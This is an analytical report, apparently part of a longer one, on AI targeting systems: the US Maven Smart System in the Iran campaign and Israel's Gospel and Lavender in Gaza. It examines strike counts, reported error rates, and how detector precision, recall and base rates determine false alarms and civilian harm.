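Cooper's assurance covers the last decision in the chain. Manson told Hendrix that when she spent time with MSS's developers in 2023 and 2024, people had a role at six points in the cycle leading to a strike. She said computers were replacing them at three of these points, and the person was becoming a supervisor at one.

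*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes US forces using Maven for most of the targeting chain, from combining intelligence to planning attacks. This description relies on Stanley's March demonstration, which can't show how often US forces used these functions or for which targets.

Officials have said more about logistics. During the first two weeks, data scientists at Transportation Command built about 33 tools inside MSS, according to The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026), which summarises a DefenseScoop interview. One picked out diplomatic cables likely to affect flights and basing. Another summarised the past 24 hours in about 15 seconds, a task that had previously taken four to five people hours. About half of the tools were still in use in the autumn.

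### Counting the strikes

The figure usually given for the first day is over 1,000 targets. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* uses it and adds that Israel struck over 750 more. Central Command's first update gave 900, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026). Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) and Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM* (2026) give later totals. The running totals below all come from the US military or the White House, and the daily averages are calculated from them.

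| Time since the start | Targets struck by the US so far | Average per day since the previous count | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 900 | 900 | The Jerusalem Post |
| 48 hours | 1,200 | 300 | The Jerusalem Post |
| 72 hours | 1,700 | 500 | The Jerusalem Post |
| 4 days | Over 2,000 | About 300 | Airwars |
| 11 days | Over 5,500 | About 500 | DefenseScoop |
| About a month | Over 12,300 | Roughly 340 | Kurdistan24 |
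| 38 days | Over 13,000 | Roughly 100 | Klare |

Airwars points out that targets, strikes and munitions are different. One strike can release several bombs, and several strikes can hit one target. US officials don't seem to distinguish between them. In April, the White House counted more than 2,000 command-and-control targets and 1,450 industrial ones. In May, *Statement from Adm. Brad Cooper Before the House Committee on Armed Services* (Cooper, 2026) gave the same two numbers as counts of strikes. It gave a total of over 13,500 strikes in more than 10,200 sorties. Kurdistan24 reports 13,000 combat flights in the first month alone, so the two flight counts must include different things.

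A ceasefire ended the main campaign in April, but US strikes continued on a smaller scale. Singh's *US military says it completed 13th consecutive night of strikes on Iran* (2026) reports that the 13th night of attacks was completed on 23 July. The Vanguard USA's *U.S. Jets Strike IRGC Missile Site on Iran's Qeshm Island* (2026) reports that the US has also carried out limited, unannounced strikes since early September and hit a missile site on Qeshm Island on 17 November. Maven's role in these later strikes is unclear.

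### Was it a tenfold increase?

CSIS writes that MSS helped the US strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, "a tenfold increase over what was possible in the pre-MSS era". That implies an earlier limit of about 100 a day, but CSIS gives no source for this limit and doesn't name a campaign it applied to.

The historical record doesn't fit such a low limit. The US opened the 1991 Gulf War with strikes on 150 separate targets, according to Airwars. The US military described the first day in Iran as having roughly twice the firepower of the first day of the 2003 Iraq war. Firepower isn't the same as targets, but a doubling is much less than a tenfold rise. Airwars also observed that air forces rarely declared more than 250 targets in a day before October 2023, which may be a better comparison. The first day in Iran had about four times that number, which is still a large increase.

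Several things besides software could explain it. According to CSIS's study of the air campaign, US forces worked on the first day from a target list that Central Command had kept for years. Many entries must have been fixed sites, such as the weapons factories in Cooper's breakdown, which planners can locate and study long before a war. The US had also gathered aircraft and long-range missiles in the region and chose to use a great many of them at once.

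Perhaps the strongest evidence against crediting MSS with the first day's total is that US forces had the same software on the second day and struck only about 300 targets. CSIS suggests commanders were saving long-range missiles, which cost around $3.5 million each. The pace rose again between the seventh and tenth days, when weaker Iranian air defences let aircraft drop bombs costing less than $100,000. It then settled at 300 to 500 targets a day because aircraft needed maintenance, crews needed rest and, probably, the original list was running out.

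Central Command already had the Maven Smart System (MSS) during its 2025 campaign against the Houthis in Yemen, when it struck just over 1,000 targets in 52 days, or about 20 a day. The pace of a campaign also depends on how many targets a government wants to hit and how many aircraft it sends, which the software doesn't determine.

MSS may still have made a difference by helping staff check old entries on the list, match weapons to targets and find new targets once the list ran short. CSIS says that identifying and validating new targets takes time, and the software should help most with this work. But Manson told Hendrix that the first day's total "doesn't have to be because of AI". To measure the effect of MSS, we would need to know how many targets were ready before the war, how many MSS added, and how long staff spent on each with and without it. The Pentagon hasn't published any of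 these figures.

### From 100 to 5,000 targets a day

A related claim, from Manson's reporting, is that computer vision raised the number of targets from under 100 a day to about 1,000, and that language models then raised it to 5,000. GZERO Media (2026), summarising her account, refers to targets that the system could "process", which means capacity. US forces have never reported striking anything like 5,000 targets in a day.

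The figures also match the tenfold and fivefold speed gains that an NGA official described to Manson. Starting from 100, those multipliers give 1,000 and then 5,000. The daily totals and the multipliers are therefore probably the same claim and shouldn't count as independent support. CSIS's tenfold figure may have the same origin, with a gain in processing speed restated as a gain in strikes.

"Process" could mean that the software detected an object, that an analyst reviewed it or that a commander approved it. It could arguably also include dismissing a false detection in two seconds. Processing 5,000 targets a day means one every 17 seconds around the clock, though several people working in parallel would each have longer. A senior US targeting officer gave a more modest estimate in 2024, saying he could decide on 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it. That gain is less than threefold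 and is also one person's estimate, but it clearly refers to an officer's decisions.

If the 5,000 figure is roughly right, the software could handle at least ten times as many targets as the US struck on a typical day in Iran, so it would not have limited the number of strikes. The limits would most likely have been aircraft, munitions and the time people need to validate a target.

### NATO and Poland

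NATO bought its own version, MSS NATO, in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. It planned to start using the system within 30 days. NATO used it in the exercise Steadfast Deterrence that May, and in October it was the main platform for coordinating forces in the exercise Steadfast Duel. NATO is publicly known to have used the system only in exercises and headquarters work, not in strikes. This shows that staffs from many countries can work on the platform, but adds little evidence on how well it finds real targets.

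In late 2026 Poland signed a five-year contract worth about $300 million to give MSS to every branch of its armed forces under the name Saturn. TechRadar's *Palantir signs another major government defense deal* reports that the contract followed three years of tests, talks and exercises. Poland says it will hold all the data and encryption keys and that an authorised person will always decide whether to act. Clubic's *Alors que l'Europe cherche des alternatives souveraines, la Pologne mise sur Palantir* points out that Poland hasn't published the contract, so outsiders can't check the terms. Some other NATO members are moving away from Palantir. Clubic reports that Denmark has apparently suspended talks about Maven and that the Dutch armed forces want a European alternative by 2028.

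### How many people use Maven?

Albon (2024) reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* that the Pentagon's May 2024 contract would open MSS to thousands of users. A year later Maven had over 20,000 active users, four times as many as in March 2024, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*. Mazol's September 2026 total of over 100,000 appears to be the latest from officials. CSIS extrapolated its estimate of roughly 80,000 from Palantir's claim that the number of users doubles every six months.

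The number of Maven users depends heavily on how a user is defined. In 2024 Central Command had about 13,000 Maven accounts, but only about 2,500 people logged in at least a few times a week. If Mazol's figure counts accounts, and a similar share of account holders log in that often, then about 20,000 people use the system at least a few times a week.

The total also covers a growing range of uses. Croxton reports that the Pentagon is extending MSS to supply chains, budgeting and force readiness.

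## How did Israel's systems in Gaza select buildings and people?

Israel has used two systems to suggest targets in Gaza. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other sites. Lavender holds information on people, and Israeli intelligence officers who used it say it scored almost everyone in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The Israeli military confirms that both tools exist but denies that Lavender works this way.

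Scoring people is harder than labelling trucks. A detector can learn the shape of a missile launcher, and anyone who walks up to the launcher can confirm what it is. A fighter at home looks like anyone else, so software has to infer his role from indirect signs, such as whom he phones. His brother, landlord and doctor may show some of the same signs. People can also know all the facts about someone and still disagree about the label, so whoever prepares the training examples has to decide. One officer who criticised Lavender asked whether a man who helps Hamas without a salary, or who used to belong to it, counts as an operative.

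### The Gospel

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) first used the Gospel in an operation in 2021. In an article last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes a tool that combines separate datasets and suggests which physical objects an analyst should examine. The analyst must then check the basis for the suggestion, and an authorised officer must approve the target.

Aviv Kohavi, who led the IDF until 2023, said its targets division produced 100 targets a day in the May 2021 war, when it had previously produced 50 a year. Hundreds of people work in that division, so the Gospel did not produce those targets alone. Another estimate is that the Gospel produced about 200 targets in that war, or fewer than 20 a day. The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, found a gap in the training data because the IDF had kept examples of targets but discarded the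 cases that analysts had rejected. A model trained on such data has few examples of harmless buildings that resemble military ones. It is unclear whether the IDF has since fixed this.

In November 2023, *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a joint investigation by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call, reported that the Gospel could generate targets almost automatically. The investigation's sources were seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. Its title is a former officer's description of what the system made possible.

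The investigation also shows why a correct suggestion can still lead to extensive destruction. By the IDF's count, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days were "power targets", a class that includes high-rises and public buildings. One source, who had taken part in earlier campaigns, described orders to look for towers where half a floor could be attributed to Hamas. Even if software were right about the half floor, a commander would still decide whether to bring down the whole tower. We don't know how many of these towers the Gospel had proposed.

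### How Lavender reportedly scored people

The two outlets published a second investigation in April 2024, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024). Six intelligence officers who had served in the war told them that Lavender rated people from 1 to 100. It learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looked for those characteristics in everyone else.

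A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence unit, gives examples of such characteristics, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. The book doesn't mention Lavender, so the characteristics Lavender used may differ. If Lavender used the ones in the book, the war would have caused a distribution shift. On 13 October 2023 the IDF told 1.1 million people to leave northern Gaza, and a large part of the population then moved often and changed phones.

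Computer scientist Rainer Rehak and legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock published a paper on Lavender in June 2026. In an interview about it, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Rehak and Woodcock, 2026), they identify Lavender's method as positive-unlabelled learning. The developers give the model a few confirmed members and treat everyone else as unknown, and the model scores people by their similarity to the confirmed members. A score of 80 therefore needn't mean an 80% chance of membership. Their analysis relies on journalists' investigations, including those by +972, so it explains the earlier testimony more than it confirms it.

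A source who had worked with Lavender's data scientists told +972 that the confirmed cases used to train the system included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. The source thought this made Lavender more likely to pick out civilians, because it had learned from people who communicate as civilians do.

At its peak, the list named about 37,000 people as potential targets. The investigation does not report how many of them the IDF attacked or killed.

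### From a name to a bombed house

The IDF also had tools that tracked listed people and alerted an officer when they entered their family homes. According to the Lavender investigation, one of these tools was called "Where's Daddy?". One source recalled adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped.

Tracking adds errors that checking names can't catch. A senior officer, called B. in the investigation, said most mistakes happened when a target had given his phone to his son, his older brother or someone else, and the IDF then bombed that person at home. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) raises the broader question of whether phone location alone is accurate enough for a strike.

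About two weeks into the war, according to the sources, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found that it was right about 90% of them. The army then allowed officers to adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. For junior targets, B. spent about 20 seconds confirming that the person was a man, often by listening to a voice, a check that could catch women listed by mistake but not men.

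B. did "dozens" of these checks a day. Even 90 would take only half an hour, so the workload at this step doesn't explain why the checks were so short. Another officer said they were short because a junior militant wasn't worth the time.

Two sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed strikes to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. B. said the limit fell to five after a week and later rose again. For strikes on some senior commanders, the limit was over 100. A US general who helped run the air campaign against Islamic State said the American limit for a low-level commander was typically zero, and that he had needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians.

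The sources don't entirely agree about timing. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two. But others said approval to rely on Lavender came about two weeks in, and one said the tracking list grew to tens of thousands some weeks later. If the bombing stopped that early, most of it happened before the approval. This makes it hard to say how many strikes relied on names nobody had properly checked.

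### The military's denial

In its April 2024 reply to the Guardian, the IDF said it doesn't use AI that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". In its longer account, the IDF added that being listed in the database can't be the sole basis for treating someone as a target, and that commanders assess the expected civilian harm separately for each strike.

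Both accounts could be partly true, since much of this describes what IDF procedures require, while the officers described what they did. The IDF's denial that it uses prediction is harder to reconcile with other evidence. In a 2023 lecture, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people make the final decisions. +972 obtained the footage, and Israeli media had covered the lecture at the time. The system he described may not have been Lavender, or the IDF may have stopped using it by April 2024. Still, his lecture is better evidence of scoring than the anonymous testimony, because he was in charge of such work and spoke before the dispute began.

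The Washington Post's December 2024 investigation found that senior IDF officers disagreed about the quality of AI-gathered intelligence, whether recommendations received enough scrutiny, and whether the focus on AI had weakened Israel's intelligence capabilities, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary. The dispute about scrutiny between the military and a few whistleblowers therefore also existed among senior officers. The summary gives no error rate or review time.

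### What has come out since

In September 2025 Microsoft ended Unit 8200's access to its Azure cloud services, after the Guardian reported that Israel was using phone calls from mass surveillance to find bombing targets. This supports the claim that Israel collected communications on a huge scale but doesn't show how Lavender used them. In 2026 Haaretz obtained internal IDF documents about Server in the Sky, software aboard Hermes drones that detects and classifies targets in video. It is much closer to Maven's detectors than to Lavender.

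The documentary *NAZA*, named after a Hebrew acronym for collateral damage, premiered in Venice in September 2026 with testimony from 24 anonymous Israeli military insiders. The New Indian Express' *Oscar-winning Israeli filmmakers' documentary on Gaza war premieres at Venice Film Festival* notes that the film builds on the reporting of 2023 to 2025. Yuval Abraham, one of its directors, worked on that reporting, so some of the 24 may also have been sources for it. The Guardian's 2024 coverage did not add a separate set of witnesses, because +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the paper, as Fortune (2024) reported.

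The IDF first objected that nobody could verify who the film's witnesses were. In a ten-page reply on 1 October, reported in Fabian's *‘Distorted, misleading, and disingenuous’*, it argued that the interviewees had mostly seen the early intelligence stages and were guessing about the rest. The IDF also said its directives had never automatically authorised strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk. A military source quoted in JNS's *‘No strike was ever decided based on an algorithm’* listed the later stages as planning, legal review, a commander's approval and a reassessment in real time.

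This objection is reasonable for testimony from someone who only handled names, since an analyst who spends 20 seconds on a man may not know what a lawyer later asks about him. But two of the officers in the 2024 investigation had served in target operation rooms, where they would have seen more of the process, and both described the civilian limits. The later stages also catch a wrong name only if someone checks the man's identity again.

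The IDF hasn't published Lavender's error rate or the time its officers spent on each target. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* reports that the organisation sent the IDF detailed questions in May 2024 and received no answer. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, argues that outsiders can't fully judge the claims without access to the systems, which still seems right. The evidence that Israel built software to score people is fairly strong, but the reported 20-second reviews, 10% error rate and limits on civilian deaths depend on the accounts of anonymous officers.

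### What could a 10% error mean?

A "10% error" could mean that 10% of the people on the list aren't fighters, or that 10% of all civilians end up on it. In a hypothetical town of 10,000 adults, 500 of them fighters, a system that lists 270 of the fighters would also list 30 civilians under the first meaning and 950 under the second.

If 10% of the listed people aren't fighters, a list of 300 names has 30 civilians and 270 fighters. If 10% of the town's 9,500 civilians are listed, the same 270 fighters appear alongside 950 civilians, so 78% of the 1,220 names are civilians. The second percentage is much higher because the town has 19 civilians for every fighter.

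The IDF's reported check sampled people whom Lavender had already selected, so the 10% should be the share of wrong names on the list. The list's length supports this reading. Gaza had very roughly 600,000 adult men, so wrongly flagging 10% of them would have produced about 60,000 names, well above the 37,000 on the list.

A 10% error rate across all 37,000 names would mean 3,700 people were wrongly listed, but the true figure could be quite different. +972 describes the check as measuring "affiliation with Hamas", yet elsewhere treats the 10% as people outside Hamas's military wing. A police officer employed by the Hamas government might be affiliated without being a fighter. If the checkers counted such people as correctly listed, more than 10% of the list weren't fighters. The checkers may also have relied on some of the same intelligence as Lavender, and so repeated its mistakes. Sampling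 error matters less, since a random sample of 300 would have a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points either way.

### Lowering the threshold

The error rate also depends on the minimum score, as it does with a detector. These invented figures for the same town show what can happen as an officer lowers the minimum.

| Minimum score | Fighters listed | Civilians listed | Names on the list | Share wrong |
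|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 270 | 30 | 300 | 10% |
| 70 | 360 | 120 | 480 | 25% |
| 60 | 420 | 420 | 840 | 50% |

If the scores are at all accurate, the most obvious fighters are near the top, and each step down adds fewer fighters and more civilians. Civilians therefore make up a larger share of the newly added names than of the whole list. Lowering the cutoff from 80 to 70 adds 180 people, half of them civilians, and lowering it to 60 adds another 360, of whom 300 are civilians. An officer who had checked the list at 80 and still assumed a 10% error at 60 would greatly underestimate how many civilians were on it.

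B. said that in Gaza, officers lowered the threshold for attack on days without enough targets because their superiors were shouting for more. When they defined an operative more broadly, the system began to list police and civil defence workers. If the IDF checked the system's accuracy at a higher threshold than the one that produced the 37,000 names, the estimate of 3,700 people wrongly listed is probably too low.

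### Which harm comes from the model?

Suppose the air force bombs all 300 people on the town's first list at home, and each strike also kills three civilians. The dead would include 930 civilians, made up of the 30 wrongly listed people and 900 others. The model's mistakes account for 120 of these deaths, the 30 people and the 90 who died with them. The other 810 civilians died in strikes on real fighters, and a model that made no mistakes would not have saved them. Their deaths follow from the decision to attack junior fighters at home and accept the cost. (The legal test for that decision, proportionality, is a separate matter.)

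If an officer lowers the minimum score to 70, the same calculation gives 1,560 civilian deaths. The model hasn't changed, so the 630 extra deaths come from the officer's choice of threshold.

The reported limits on civilian deaths can't simply replace the three in this example, because actual deaths could have been lower than the limit, or higher where the IDF misjudged who was at home. +972 says the IDF's automated estimates sometimes got this wrong. Rehak and Woodcock's interview includes a calculation that treats 15 deaths per target as a minimum, but the officers described a maximum.

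This way of dividing the harm probably understates the software's part. The officers said the army could investigate each person by hand when the list held a few dozen senior commanders, but turned to automation once it decided to target tens of thousands of junior members. Without Lavender, many of the correctly identified fighters might never have been listed, and the IDF might not have bombed their homes. One officer said that when a strike fell through, they moved straight on to the next target because another 36,000 were waiting.

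## How often are machine detections right?

The US government hasn't published how often Maven's current detectors are right. The two figures people quote most are 25%, for an experimental Air Force model in 2021, and 60%, for Maven in 2024. Neither figure is much use unless the reader knows what the testers counted, because a detector can find nearly every vehicle in a region even when most of the objects it flags are not vehicles.

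### Precision, recall and false alarms

Suppose a detector examines 10,000 vehicles, 50 of them missile launchers, and produces these (invented) results.

| | Flagged as a launcher | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Other vehicles | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 244 | 9,756 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of launchers that the system finds, here 45 out of 50, or 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of other vehicles that it wrongly flags, here 199 out of 9,950, or 2%. Precision is the share of its detections that are correct, here 45 out of 244, or about 18%. Despite the high recall and low false-alarm rate, an analyst who checked every detection would find a launcher in fewer than one in five.

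"Accuracy" usually means the share of all examined objects that the system labels correctly. This detector's accuracy is 98%. A detector that never flagged anything would score higher, at 99.5%, because it would be right about all 9,950 of the other vehicles. When the sought object is rare, accuracy mostly measures how often a system correctly leaves other objects unflagged.

An "error rate" is just as slippery. The detector in the table is wrong about 2% of ordinary vehicles, 10% of launchers and 82% of the vehicles it flags, and an official could honestly quote any of the three. (The 10% error reported for Lavender, which scored people, had the same ambiguity.)

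Which measure matters most depends on the job. A staff trying to stop a missile attack on a city needs high recall, because it will accept many false alarms to avoid missing a launcher. Before a strike, precision matters more. The minimum score affects both recall and false alarms, so a supplier that quotes only one of them gives an incomplete result.

### Why rare targets produce so many false alarms

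Precision depends on the base rate, meaning how common the sought object is among everything examined. Bayes' rule gives the relationship:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ [recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)]

In the example, the base rate is 50 out of 10,000, or 0.005. The numerator is 0.9 × 0.005 = 0.0045. The denominator is that number plus the false alarms, 0.02 × 0.995 = 0.0199, which makes 0.0244. Precision is therefore 0.0045 ÷ 0.0244, or 18%. Multiplying 0.0045 and 0.0199 by 10,000 gives the 45 launchers and 199 other vehicles in the table.

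The rule is easier to use with odds. There is one launcher for every 199 other vehicles, so before the detector runs, the odds that a given vehicle is a launcher are 1:199. The detector flags 90% of launchers and 2% of other vehicles. A launcher is therefore 45 times as likely to be flagged, so a flag multiplies the odds by 45, to 45:199.

The same detector, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, gives very different precision in different places.

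| Launchers among the vehicles examined | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98% |
| 1 in 10 | 83% |
| 1 in 200 | 18% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 2% |

The top row might represent a missile unit's own vehicle park, and the bottom row a province full of ordinary traffic. A supplier that tested a detector in the vehicle park could truthfully report 98% precision, but if a staff used the same detector to search the province, 98% of its detections would be wrong.

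Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who led the NGA until late 2025, told The Cipher Brief that a face fills about 80% of the camera's view at an airport passport gate, while an object his agency needs to identify takes up about 0.02% of a satellite image. Each image therefore has room for about 5,000 patches the size of the target. If a detector wrongly flagged one patch in a thousand, it would draw about five false boxes in an image with one real target, so its precision would be about 17% even if it never missed a target. Real detectors don't divide an image into patches this way, but they still have to reject a lot of background.

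### What a second sensor adds

One remedy is to require a second sensor to agree. Suppose the first detector uses ordinary photographs, the second uses radar with the same 90% recall and 2% false-alarm rate, and their mistakes are independent. Requiring both flags keeps 81% of the launchers (90% of 90%), or about 40, but only 0.04% of the other vehicles (2% of 2%), or about four. Precision rises from 18% to about 91%. The second flag again multiplies the odds that a flagged vehicle is a launcher by 45, from 45:199 to 2,025:199.

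Requiring both sensors to flag a vehicle also lowers recall from 90% to 81%, so the staff misses nine or ten launchers instead of five. Accepting a flag from either sensor would find 99% of the launchers but also flag about 394 other vehicles, and precision would drop to 11%.

This result depends on the sensors' errors being independent. If both sensors miss the same five launchers and flag the same 199 other vehicles, precision stays at 18% even when they agree. Two detectors running on the same drone video would probably come close to this. A camera and a radar should do much better because they measure different things. A tanker that looks like a launcher in a photograph may reflect radar differently from a launcher.

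Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that he wanted several overlapping sources to support an identification, and that the NGA was running at least three tests of "multimodal" models, which combine different kinds of data. SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*, which covers a May 2026 speech, says these data can include photographs, radar, infrared and text. Combining sources lets analysis continue when one is poor, but that benefit is different from the gain in precision above. If cloud hides the valley and the model relies on radar alone, the staff still has an answer but loses the second check. A single combined score could hide this loss unless the software also shows which sensors contributed.

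### The Air Force model that was 25% accurate

The 25% figure comes from Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official. In 2021 he described a test of an experimental target-recognition model, and Defense One reported his remarks in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The model performed well at first, with data from a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile at an angle. When testers switched to a sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, Simpson said, the model was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

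The change seems larger than the subtle tweak Defense One described. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so it isn't possible to tell from the result which of them lowered the model's performance. Simpson didn't specify whether 25% was the share of missiles the model found or the share of its detections that were correct, and the article doesn't give the number of images.

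Military Times later wrote that the model scored roughly 25% "in real conditions", but Defense One, the original source, described only a test with data from a second sensor. The test shows that one experimental model failed badly on a view it hadn't been trained on. It doesn't give an error rate for combat or for Maven.

Simpson was more worried about the model's confidence. He said it "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". This probably means its typical score was about 0.9, though it could mean the model gave high scores in 90% of cases. Either way, the model was badly calibrated. If only 25 of 100 boxes scored 0.9 are correct, instead of about 90, an officer who sets a strict minimum score of 0.8 will still see mostly mistakes.

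A detector can also lose its calibration even when the images look the same as they did in testing. Suppose developers calibrate it on a set in which half the vehicles are launchers, so that nine out of ten vehicles scored 0.9 are launchers. In the region with 10,000 vehicles, other vehicles outnumber launchers by 199 to 1. The odds that a vehicle with the same score is a launcher are then 9:199, or a chance of about 4%. Developers can correct for this if they know the base rate, but an army rarely knows how many launchers its enemy has hidden.

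### Maven's 60%

*U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts in the 18th Airborne Corps. The Maven figure comes from Katrina Manson's February 2024 article for Bloomberg. Most of Maven's training data showed deserts. Other retellings say that the object was a tank and that Maven's figure fell below 30% in snow. That drop is plausible, since US staff had to have the models retrained for Ukraine's snow and tanks in 2022, but the Pentagon hasn't released a test that would confirm it.

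There is also no public information on how many images the comparison used, which sensors produced them, how long each analyst had, or whether the analysts and the software looked at the same images.

The meaning of "correctly" is also unclear. If 60% is recall, Maven missed 40 out of every 100 tanks. If it is precision, 40 out of every 100 tank labels were wrong, and we don't know how many tanks Maven missed. The testers may also have checked only whether Maven named the right type for vehicles that someone had already found. In that case, the figure leaves out both missed vehicles and false alarms. "Correctly identify a tank" sounds most like recall or naming the type, but that is a guess from the wording.

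Even if the 60% is recall, analysts might still find more tanks with Maven than without it. If they have time to study only a tenth of the images, and the tanks are spread evenly, they will find about 8 of every 100 tanks, while software that searches every image will find 60. The software's false alarms would take up some of the analysts' time, but the comparison doesn't measure how much.

Other published figures measure different things. The report that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong is about precision, while Ukraine's statement that its Avengers detector identifies 70% of enemy equipment is about recall. These figures therefore don't show that detectors improved from under 50% to 60% and then to 70%.

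### What changes between the test and the field

Distribution shift caused both the Air Force result and Maven's trouble in Ukraine. Some shifts happen by chance, and an enemy causes others on purpose.

**Weather.** A detector trained on desert images may have learned that military vehicles are dark shapes on a pale, even background. Snow hides a vehicle's colour and part of its outline, and changes the ground around it, including tracks that might reveal it. The detector can then miss the vehicle or flag a snow-covered shed. Thick cloud completely blocks an ordinary camera's view of the ground. A map should show that area as unsearched, because an analyst might otherwise take the lack of detection boxes to mean that nothing is there.

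A launcher seen from the side has wheels, a cab and a long tube, but from overhead it is mostly a rectangle, like a fuel tanker. Low resolution makes the two even harder to tell apart. In a satellite image with 50-centimetre pixels, a truck 12 metres long and 3 metres wide covers only 24 pixels by 6. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, told Defense One that models become "brittle" when too much of their training data comes from one type of sensor or viewpoint. Developers of driverless cars can fix this by filming more streets. An armed force may have plenty of overhead footage but very little from other angles, because nobody needed it before.

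Defense One points out that pictures of pedestrians are much easier to get than pictures of Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles. A detector trained on few examples may learn details of those particular vehicles, such as one unit's paint, rather than features all launchers share.

Recall is also harder to measure for rare targets. If the test images contain only 20 launchers and the detector finds 18, its measured recall is 90%, but its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. A combined score for all vehicles can hide poor recall on rare types. In a test with 980 ordinary trucks and 20 launchers, a detector that found every truck and missed every launcher would have an overall recall of 98%.

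Developers increasingly make up for missing pictures with synthetic ones generated from real data. They can put a launcher in snow or turn it to any angle. The usefulness of these pictures depends on what developers thought to include, so they are more likely to help with a known gap than with a type of netting the developers have never seen.

**Camouflage.** Nets, paint and tree cover mainly reduce recall. If netting cut the example detector's recall from 90% to 45%, it would find about 22 launchers instead of 45. It would still wrongly flag the same 199 other vehicles, so precision would fall from 18% to about 10%.

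A good decoy scores high, so raising the minimum score removes real but partly hidden launchers before it removes decoys. Decoys can also inflate test results. If labellers working from overhead images marked a decoy as a launcher, a detector that made the same mistake would be scored as correct.

Decoys matter most when a staff relies on two sensors. In the earlier example, the pair had 91% precision. If 20 of the 199 false alarms were decoys with the right shape for the camera and metal reflectors for the radar, both sensors would flag all 20. Both would then flag about 23 vehicles that aren't launchers instead of four, and the pair's precision would fall to about 64%. Testing each sensor separately wouldn't reveal this drop, because each one's recall and false-alarm rate would be unchanged.

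The enemy can also adapt to the detector. Whitworth described his agency's targets as things that people are deliberately hiding, and an army that learns what gives its launchers away will change how it hides them. Good test results from last year are therefore weaker evidence of current accuracy in a war than they would be for software that reads road signs.

### What officials have reported since

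The NGA has made a strong claim about accuracy without publishing numbers to support it. The agency's web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* credits Maven with helping commands towards several objectives, including improving its models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". This could mean that the models have reached this level or that they are moving towards it. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, trace the wording to a speech by Whitworth in May 2024 and take it as a claim about the models in use.

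If they are right, the claim came less than three months after Bloomberg's report that analysts did much better than Maven. The claim and the report could both be true, because the NGA runs separate models for satellite images and drone video, and a detector might match an analyst on clear images of common vehicles but do much worse on tanks in snow. Whether performance is "meeting human" levels also depends on the analysts used for comparison, because one with ten seconds per image is easier to match than one with ten minutes.

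More recent official figures are mostly about speed. Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, reported that the delay in running Maven's models had improved by 80% in a year. He called distinguishing combatants from non-combatants the most vital thing in targeting, then said the best way to judge a year was "to measure how quickly you're running inference", meaning how fast the models produce their detections. Faster detection helps against a launcher that may drive away, but the 80% figure doesn't measure whether the detections are correct.

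Whitworth also said the agency was getting millions of detections a day. Even 99% precision would leave 10,000 wrong detections in every million. Most would be of no interest to a targeting staff, and an analyst who looked at them would presumably reject many.

His successor, Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, told a House subcommittee in April 2026 that analysts use Maven's computer vision to detect objects automatically and sort through images quickly. *Testimony of Lt. Gen Michele H. Bredenkamp* (Bredenkamp, 2026) gives no error rates and mentions a closed session to follow.

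Recall may matter more as analysts come to rely on software to help choose which images they open. Rear Admiral Michael Baker, the NGA's associate director for operations, said in June 2026 that computer vision runs on an image before an analyst studies it and helps the analyst know "which images to look at", according to MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*. If the detector misses a launcher, the analyst may never open that image. Precision is much easier to monitor because analysts see the false alarms. To measure recall, somebody has to search a sample of the images that the software put aside.

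The detectors have probably improved since 2024, given the millions of new labels and general progress in AI. CSIS goes further, writing that "by all accounts" the performance of MSS has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024. But its baseline is an exercise in which about 20 people matched the output of a targeting cell of more than 2,000. That result measures staff productivity, which could improve greatly without any change in precision or recall.

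### Accreditation of models

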